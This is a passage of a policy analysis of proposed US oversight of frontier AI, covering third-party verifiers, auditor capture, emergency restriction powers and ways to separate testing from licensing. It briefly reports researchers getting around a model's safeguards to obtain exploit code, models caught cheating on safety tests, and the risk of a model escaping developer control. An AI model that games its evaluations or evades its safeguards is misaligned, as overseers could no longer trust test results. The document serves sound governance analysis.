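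The June draft gave CAISI the job of certifying IVOs, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and authorised $100 million a year for it. The July bill moved the work to the new office without that funding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the nine sections and mentions no budget. The registration fees that large developers would pay could cover only the cost of registration.

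An understaffed office would be especially damaging in this design, because no company would need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the office issued that licence at the end of the year, the largest companies could wait until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and if the office never licensed one, they would never have to. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, so Congress would at least learn about the problem.

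### The revisions of November and the state laws

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised version would guarantee verifiers' access, have the government assign verifiers to developers and create an Office of AI Security. These changes answer the main complaints about the July bill. Assignment is the most important because it would stop a company from picking a lenient verifier. How much it helps will depend on details such as who makes the assignment, how long it lasts and who sets the fee, but the text was still unpublished on 29 November.

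Trahan also changed how the bill would affect state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Her office said in a summary that this targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

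Of the three, only Illinois already requires audits. Under California's SB 53, developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. If the Illinois law, California's new process for validating auditors and the revised federal bill were all in force, one developer might need an auditor for Illinois, a federal IVO and, for any audit that relied on California's process, an auditor validated by California. The overlap would cost money, but a second reviewer independent of the federal verifier could also catch a lenient report. If the governments agreed on which qualifications to recognise, they would remove much of the cost and keep that benefit.

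### Verifiers that depend on their clients

The main objection to private verifiers is that they will be lenient with the companies that hire them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a verifier expects to earn $30 million in profit from a client over several years, and that a critical report brings a 40% chance of losing the contract. Criticism would then cost it $12 million on average. If the government discovers that it was lenient, it loses its licence and all its clients. A verifier with one client would lose $30 million, so leniency is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 40%. A verifier with four equally valuable clients would lose $120 million, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10%.

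This arithmetic suggests that large verifiers should be stricter than small ones, but the partner who signs a large firm's report can have a career that depends on one client. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had thousands of clients when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies, which makes it harder for any regulator to close another.

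Credit ratings are a closer test, because the rating agencies had a form of official approval and sold judgements about risk. A rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the strongest incentive to rate generously.

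The consequences were much worse in the market for mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by bundles of home loans. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. According to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), written by a commission that Congress created, 83% of the mortgage securities given this rating that year eventually lost it. Much of this was honest error, since the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 complex securities, many of them built from mortgage bonds, and found that a leading agency had often rated them more generously than the results of its own main model supported. The securities with the largest upward adjustments later had the most severe downgrades.

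Fathom wants a competitive market, but competition among rating agencies seems to have made the problem worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and S&P. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. Competition helps when the customer wants accuracy, but a bond issuer wants a high rating, just as a developer with a launch date wants a favourable report.

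The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence for poor work and would see its reports in full, whereas the SEC had little power to supervise rating agencies until a 2006 law. Still, the Under Secretary would need enough staff to notice poor work, and the July bill does nothing to ensure that.

Congress has considered government assignment before. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board choose which credit rating agency first rated certain complex securities. Negotiators replaced it with a requirement that the SEC study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Trahan's version could also be reduced to a study and never adopted.

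### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on assignment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute have to submit a yearly report by a private environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

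They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
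- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. Repeated measurements showed that the true figures were typically higher, and that about 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors.

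The factories' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much factories differ from one another, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. An accurate report is useful only if it changes what a company does. These factories apparently cut emissions because they expected the regulator to act on bad readings, even though it often didn't punish moderate violations. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit system in 2015.

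The experiment is strong evidence that auditors become lenient when clients choose and pay them, and that a government can change this without employing the auditors itself. It is weaker evidence for assignment alone, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together. If Congress adopted assignment but let each developer negotiate the fee, or never checked the verifiers' work, it would be relying on a design that the Gujarat experiment did not test.

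The July bill would already let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. If the office had another IVO repeat a random fifth of the tests, an IVO that reported false results would run a real risk of being caught. This would work for a test with a score, such as how many simulated networks a model broke into, but much less well for the judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, because a second IVO could disagree without showing that the first had been dishonest. The Gujarat findings therefore apply more closely to an IVO the more its conclusions rest on published results that others can reproduce.

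Frontier AI would also have far fewer companies and verifiers. With five developers and three IVOs, a random draw would give a developer the same verifier in consecutive years a third of the time, and each verifier could expect to be assigned every client again. A developer could also reward a friendly verifier with other work. After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a similar ban would be easy to add to the FRONTIER Act. The ban would have to cover the free computing credits that developers give outside evaluators, or the Act would have to replace those credits with computing power from a central fund.

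Government assignment could create a new danger if an official chose each verifier. A president could send the harshest verifier to a company he wanted to punish, or the most lenient one to a friend's company. Assigning verifiers by lottery, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, would protect developers and the public from both abuses.

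## Emergency powers and their limits

Even a good verifier reports only every few months, and a danger that appears between reports may call for an emergency order. Officials issue such an order before any hearing, based on whatever they know that day, so some of these orders will be mistakes. By contrast, an authority refuses a licence only after finishing its review, and the model stays unreleased while the developer contests the decision. An ordinary recall takes a model off sale after an investigation and usually a hearing.

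A statute therefore has to settle what danger triggers an order, who decides, how much evidence that person needs, what the order can cover, how long it lasts and when a court can review it. These choices affect one another. Weak evidence is easier to accept for an order that lapses in three days than for one that lasts three months. To stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an order also has to cover the developer's internal use of its models. Older regulators differ in who decides. The health secretary can suspend a medicine without anyone else's approval, while OSHA has to ask a federal court to close a dangerous workplace. Proposals for AI differ in much the same way.

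### The order against Fable 5

The United States has already used something close to an emergency power, under a law written for another purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June that gave no details of the security concern behind it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

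*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because an export might reach a foreign military intelligence service. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly sends such "is-informed" letters, which it doesn't publish, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

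Using such a letter against an AI service stretched the law a long way. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The regulation also targets particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services using the models had some factual basis.

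The government published neither the letter nor its reasons at the time. The alarm came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't check these claims. Its stronger argument was that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so no frontier model could stay on sale if finding one were enough to force a model's withdrawal.

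On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he wrote that neither model needed a licence any more, which ended the restriction after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It had worked with the government on a new filter that recognises the technique in the Amazon report and sends the request to an older model. Fable 5 can still find the same vulnerabilities, but the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also catches more harmless coding requests.

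No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. Many short emergency orders would also end before a court ruled on them, and officials could then use the same untested legal theory again.

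Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. If Fable 5 could help someone break into a hospital's network, an American criminal would be as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the letter left Americans free to use it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would begin as a preview for a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Nobody has reported a formal order. Park's *The Federal Gate* puts the number of partners at about 20 and quotes a memo in which Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

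The request followed concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. It was unclear how officials decided which customers qualified. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, AFP reported, 13 days after the preview began.

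### Whether the voluntary scheme had become a licence

When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing programme was really a compulsory licensing system. After the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that events had proved him right.

The GPT-5.6 preview is good evidence for Ball's view. For 13 days OpenAI could give the model only to customers that officials had approved, which is much like selling under a licence. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but this would have been very risky, because two weeks earlier the same government had shut down its closest rival's best models with a letter on a Friday evening. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the June order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases". ARI, which wants much stricter rules than Ball does, similarly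 complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Ball's explanation is less convincing than his description. The Fable 5 letter relied on export law, which the department could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. The letter also predated the voluntary framework, which the administration finished only in August. Ball predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a satisfactory safety standard, but it let both models go on general sale before the framework was final. The restrictions look more like improvised emergency measures than a licensing system, which would have had an application, a test and a decision.

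The June order's disclaimer about compulsory licensing doesn't affect export law, so a company that declines a voluntary review can't know whether another letter will follow. Ball was therefore right that companies were under pressure and had no way of finding out what would satisfy the government.

### How Congress could write the power

The main proposals would replace this improvisation with rules, but they differ on who makes the first decision. The table compares them with the June letter.

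| Design | Trigger | Who decides first | What an order can cover | How long it lasts without a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Risk to national security, including use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce secretary | Use by foreign nationals | Until the secretary withdraws it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Development, release and internal use | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
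| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release and use | It can't begin without a judge |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in the statute | Development, release and internal use | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of danger, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

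The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The department would have to show the developer the information it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. However, the secretary would appoint any hearing officer. To extend the restriction beyond 45 days, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

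The bill's trigger is looser than it sounds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which can include a present risk of harm that is still far off. A secretary could argue that a model poses a present risk because it might help someone build a weapon in two years. This allows early action but weakens the main limit on the power.

An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered copy. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with the developer to evade it, but not someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was acting alone.

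The act would give this power to the office that sent the June letter. It would have improved the June process in some ways, because Lutnick would have had to say what would end the restriction, explain his reasons to Congress within three days and show Anthropic his evidence if it asked for a hearing. But an 18-day restriction would have ended within the first 45 days, when courts could hear only constitutional claims. The secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones. He must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who can't stop him. A secretary could therefore still act on one company's complaint about another without a judge ever examining the evidence.

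The bill would also bar all officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect, possibly including an informal request like the one OpenAI received. But officials could say they had acted for a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies, which was one of the grounds for the June letter. A developer that needed the government's goodwill might also choose not to sue.

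Anthropic's draft bill gives a company much more protection. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing the draft privately to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which excludes chemical and nuclear weapons. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

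A judge would probably have rejected the restriction on Fable 5 if the evidence was as thin as Anthropic says. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that would have protected it in June, but the rule would protect its competitors equally. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's main weakness is that a model could stay in use while lawyers prepared the case and a judge tried to understand a technical dispute.

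ARI's plan would let the government act before going to court, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had until the evening of Monday 15 June to go to court or let Fable 5 return. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. ARI doesn't specify the length of that period, which matters as much as the 72-hour limit.

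The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency power over AI systems to the Homeland Security Department, which would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The trigger could be broad or narrow. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a power over systems that *could* cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring describe a power to shut down systems when they *cause* certain catastrophic incidents, which might mean officials could not act until an incident had occurred.

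The act's most useful idea is to require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. An order can restrict a model only as precisely as the available controls allow. In June, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off completely but could not exclude one group of users, so a restriction meant for some people applied to everyone.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act, separate from the proposal of the same name in Senator Warner's July framework. Their outline can't be compared with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause. This matters for emergency powers because a single clause can determine whether a company waits three days or 45 days for an independent ruling.

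### Whether the tester should hold the power

None of these plans clearly lets the people who test a model stop it themselves. They would have to persuade a cabinet secretary, another senior official or a judge.

The argument for giving testers emergency powers is that they see the evidence first and understand it best. Referring a problem to someone else takes time that a fast attack may not allow, and each handover loses detail. A tester who has read the transcripts knows whether a model arrived at an attack by accident or planned it, while a secretary may see only a one-page summary. If the result is classified, few other officials may be able to read the transcripts.

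The argument against giving testers emergency powers is that they would be judging their own findings, which is also why they are poor judges of appeals. Testers could also lose access to models where cooperation is voluntary. Companies show models to UK AISI before release partly because it can only advise them. If it could also stop a launch, some would show it their models later or not at all.

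But a separate decision-maker helps only if they listen to the testers. In June, Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not communicate with other agencies. If that is right, the department that restricted Fable 5 employed the government's main civilian testers but made little use of them. The FRONTIER Act would not fully prevent this from happening again, because it allows a provisional order without a technical assessment.

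A reasonable compromise would let the testing body impose a hold of up to 72 hours, which would then end unless an official outside that body confirmed it. The testers could act while the evidence was fresh, and someone else would decide whether they had been right. Mistakes would cost developers fairly little. In the invented figures used earlier for failed tests, about six safe models fail for every dangerous one. Six mistaken three-day holds would cost developers a total of 18 days of sales, which is how long the single restriction on Fable 5 lasted.

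### An ambiguous result on day 29

Suppose Heron is in a 30-day review like the one OpenAI proposes, in which the tester can't block a release and the developer may go ahead when time runs out. The company plans to launch on day 31. On day 29 the laboratory finds that Heron, with its safeguards on, took control of a simulated water company in three of 40 runs. In two of those three runs, a wrongly configured router had given it a head start. The laboratory can repeat the test on a corrected network, but it won't have the results until the end of day 35. The testers think there is a 15% chance that the ability is real.

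Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory calls the Commerce Department that afternoon. The secretary gives the company notice and a day to respond. Most companies would probably offer to postpone the launch or block requests related to hacking, so no order would be necessary. If this company refuses, the secretary can issue a provisional order on day 30, even though nobody has finished a technical assessment. By its terms, the order ends if the repeated test finds no successful intrusions.

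If the second test clears Heron on day 35, the secretary must lift the order and the company launches about five days late. If it confirms the danger, the order can run until day 75 while the company has its hearing. This works well if the secretary is honest. But a secretary who wants to punish the company can dispute the second test's result, and the company could lose 45 days, a quarter of a six-month profitable period, before it can ask a court to examine the evidence.

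Under Anthropic's draft, the department's lawyers would have about a day to convince a judge that the risk is imminent, and their best evidence would be one clean success in 40 runs. Federal judges can issue temporary orders very quickly, and if the draft preserves that power, a cautious judge might grant a week's delay. Another might reasonably decide that one run proves too little. Heron would then go on sale on day 31, four days before the result of the second test. If a private evaluator under the bill ran the tests, the department might hear even later, because evaluators have to report within 72 hours of *completing* their assessment. An evaluator that waited for the second test could lawfully report on day 38, a week after the launch.

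Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on how the company releases the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each day of delay costs the company $10 million, so a five-day hold costs $50 million. Suppose also that Heron runs only on the company's computers and that, if the ability is real, there is a 2% chance that an attacker uses it to do $5 billion of damage before the second test is finished. With a 15% chance that the ability is real, the expected damage is $15 million, so a complete hold costs more than it saves. An order that blocked only hacking requests might cost $5 million and remove most of the risk. If the company instead plans to publish Heron's parameters, it can never withdraw the model, and the chance of such an attack at some point might be 30% if the ability is real. The expected damage would then be $225 million, and the same three runs would easily justify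 a five-day hold.

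## Ways to keep the roles apart

In the Heron example, the secretary or judge had to rely on a single laboratory's results. Those results would be harder to trust if the laboratory had also decided what counted as dangerous, or if it depended on Heron's developer for money. In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues responded to Hassabis with a plan to prevent both problems. It would separate the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, from the evaluators' shared testing equipment and from the evaluations themselves, and would fund each separately.

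### Specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

AI companies could not fund the specifications. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would write them or where the neutral money would come from, though governments and charitable foundations are the obvious candidates. The companies would pay for the shared equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that already runs benchmarks. If every evaluator used the same equipment, outsiders could compare the results.

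Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Together they could coordinate the evaluators already working in governments, nonprofits and universities.

The industry has been moving in another direction. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning their own standards body. Under the three-way split, such a body could buy the testing equipment but could not define what "safe" means.

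Nguyen and colleagues also want agreements lasting several years that cover both funding and access to models, including models a company uses only internally. At present, a company decides before each release whether to give an evaluator access. Under such an agreement, a company that disliked a report in the second year would still have to pay and provide access in the third. But if the agreement were only a contract, a rich company might prefer to break it and pay damages, so a legal duty to give access would be safer.

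For secret findings, a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies would tell evaluators about real threats but would not write the tests. Results would come in three tiers. The public might learn that Heron was rated "high" for hacking, the developer would learn which safeguard had failed, and only cleared staff would learn which power-station software Heron had broken into. Nguyen and colleagues want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. The cleared group would still influence the tests somewhat, since it would choose which threats to mention.

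Duffy argued most strongly for separation in an August podcast, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *Lawfare Daily* (2026), saying that evaluators should not determine the safety specifications. This seems to conflict with the experience of UK AISI, which caught models cheating partly because it ran tests it had written. The conflict is smaller if the specification sets only the danger and the acceptable result. For example, it might require that a model with its safeguards on not help a beginner take over a hospital's network, and the evaluators would then build the simulated hospital. They would still need to tell the specification writers quickly when a limit made no sense. Tabassi said in the same podcast that an AI regulator has to develop its measurement tools while using them.

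The plan separates standard-setting from verification but leaves open who designates, licenses or suspends models. Other ways of dividing the roles fill some of those gaps.

### A threshold that the enforcer can't move

California's SB 53 separates designation from enforcement. The Legislature set the thresholds, and only the Legislature can change them. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to do so, after considering international standards, federal law and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

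An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general, who enforces the law, redefine "large developer" by regulation. The final version removed this power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general therefore can't widen the definition in order to sue a company the law doesn't cover.

This is slow, because every change needs a new bill. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been faster because it had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to approval. That is probably better for a technology that changes this quickly, provided that whoever approves the update neither tests models nor prosecutes developers.

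### Accreditors that do not test

Two international standards already separate testing from the approval of testers. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their staff are competent and their methods valid, and to estimate the uncertainty in their measurements. ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the bodies that accredit laboratories, and forbids them from selling the kind of testing they accredit. An accreditor that sold testing could refuse to accredit its competitors or be lenient with its own laboratory.

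The European AI Act has a similar rule for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, though not for frontier models. *Article 28* bars the authority that approves these bodies from offering the services they provide, and requires that the officials who decide on an application be different from those who assessed the applicant. OpenAI's blueprint would not meet a strict version of this rule, because CAISI would both test models and certify private testers. Moving certification to another part of NIST, which already has a laboratory accreditation programme, would help a little, but both offices would still answer to the same director.

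Accreditation can take many months, and approval adds more time. Under Article 30 of the European act, a tester with an accreditation certificate may have to wait two weeks to see whether the Commission or another country objects, and a tester without one may have to wait two months. The accreditor also needs people who understand frontier testing, which leaves fewer of them for the laboratories.

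A certificate can mislead people too. It shows that a laboratory carries out its methods competently, but those methods could still miss the danger. Tabassi worries that when a certifier announces that a model has "passed", the public takes this to mean the model is safe.

### A board for audit standards

Somebody has to keep the methods up to date. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards for AI audits do harm because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and became able to interpret and create images. International standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), although a committee can start sooner.

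Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that issues guidance whenever a new question arises, as the board for American accounting standards does. They would also require auditors to report the failures they found even if the developer fixed them before release. Otherwise, if an auditor found 11 dangerous failures and the company fixed them all, the public would see a clean report and not learn that the company's own staff had missed them.

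Brundage and colleagues would give their "auditor of auditors" more power. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to supervise accounting firms. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes standards for auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. The government would give final approval to the standards. The nonprofit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which would make it harder for a company to shop for an auditor with lenient methods.

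Such a board needs its own experts and a reliable income. It also needs political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the measure failed in the Senate. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single government could control the board. That would help protect it from a vindictive president, but Congress might be reluctant to let foreign governments help choose who supervises American auditors. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent capture by the industry.

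### Who keeps the secret tests

Developers can sometimes see test problems that outsiders assume are hidden from them. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which produced the problems, then acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for them and could see most of them. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch was also preparing a smaller set that OpenAI could not see. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to rely on its word.

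An independent custodian would store the tests, record who had seen each one and release them only for a review. MLCommons would be a poor custodian of frontier tests, because AI companies are among its members and, under the three-way split, would pay for its equipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive "canary" data in the tests. If a later model can reproduce the data, its developer probably trained it on the tests.

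Secret test tasks are easier to protect in storage than in use, because the developer can record any questions a tester sends to a model on the developer's computers. If a custodian has 600 secret tasks and each review exposes 60 of them, 20 reviews a year would use up the supply in six months, and a demanding task like Zero Energy takes months to build. The tester could instead run the model on its own computers, as Senator Warner's July bill would allow, but it would then need a copy of the model's parameters, which would put the model at greater risk of theft. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

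### A separate incident investigator

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, people want to give an AI version of FINRA many jobs, including writing evaluation standards and investigating testing failures. Such a body would sometimes be investigating its own standards. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to avoid this kind of conflict. An investigator for frontier models would need the right to preserve logs, interview employees and run the model involved. It should investigate testers as well as developers, since UK AISI has had an accident.

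The United States has tried something similar for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and security experts from private companies, reported in 2024 that avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the Homeland Security Department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. The board existed under an executive order and had no power to demand evidence. An AI investigator would need a statute to establish it and to give it that power.

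California has separated only the collection of incident reports from the other roles. Developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised totals each year, according to a California Legislature analysis. Totals can show that break-ins are becoming more common, but not why a particular one happened. A full investigation needs scarce technical staff, and its report may have to leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack.

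### An appeal to people who did not run the test

A tribunal would stop testers from judging complaints about their own work. The European Medicines Agency does this inside one organisation by appointing different lead assessors when a company asks it to re-examine a negative opinion on a medicine. The company has 60 days to submit its reasons, and the committee has another 60 to reconsider. Four months would be most of the time that a frontier model is profitable, so an AI tribunal would have to decide within days or weeks.

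Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded. Any remaining disputes would go to arbitration while the rest of the audit continued. Arbitration is cheaper than a tribunal, but arbitrators the company helped choose would have less authority with the public.

An industry body could hear the appeals itself, as FINRA does before a case reaches the SEC. But Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, so a losing developer might challenge the body's right to exist as well as its decision. A public tribunal would be less vulnerable to that challenge. Its members would need technical knowledge, no ties to the parties and, for some tests, security clearances. Few people meet all three conditions, and vacancies could stop the tribunal from working, as they did with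 the workplace safety tribunal.

### Three designs

These instruments can be combined in many ways. The table compares one body that holds every power with two designs that divide the powers. The private design follows the FRONTIER Act but adds assignment by lottery.

| Power | One combined body | Public tester, separate licensor | Licensed private testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The body | The legislature, with yearly updates by a department that doesn't test or license | The legislature, with updates by a regulator |
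| Standard-setting | The body | A standards institute sets the limits and the tester writes the tasks | The regulator sets minimum requirements and each tester chooses its tests |
| Verification | The body | A government laboratory | Private firms, assigned by lottery |
| Licensing | The body | A licensing authority, which must approve any model that passes | Nobody licenses models; the regulator licenses the testers |
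| Emergency power | The body | The laboratory for 72 hours, then a cabinet official | A cabinet official, after a tester's warning |

### A danger that no standard covers

Suppose the standards cover only hacking, and a tester notices by chance that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. This is close to the current US position, and Nguyen said in the podcast that the administration's process has no way to deal with an unexpected biological finding.

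The combined body does best because it can hold the model, write a biological test and apply it within weeks. However, the developer will complain that the rules changed during the review.

The design with a separate licensor fails if the danger is serious but not urgent. The laboratory can hold the model for 72 hours, but the cabinet official may see no emergency, and the standards institute might need two months to set a limit. Meanwhile, the licensing authority has to approve the model because it passed every existing test. The duty to approve prevents officials from inventing conditions, but here it requires them to let a dangerous model go on sale. A statute could fix this by letting the institute set a temporary limit within a week, which would lapse unless the institute adopted it through the ordinary procedure.

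Private testers have more freedom to look beyond a list, and several firms are more likely than one to try something unusual. But a firm that finds a danger can't stop the release unless a cabinet official agrees the danger is imminent, and the other firms may not hear about it. Nguyen suggests a rapid response team of evaluators and academics to check biological claims, which would help under any of the designs.

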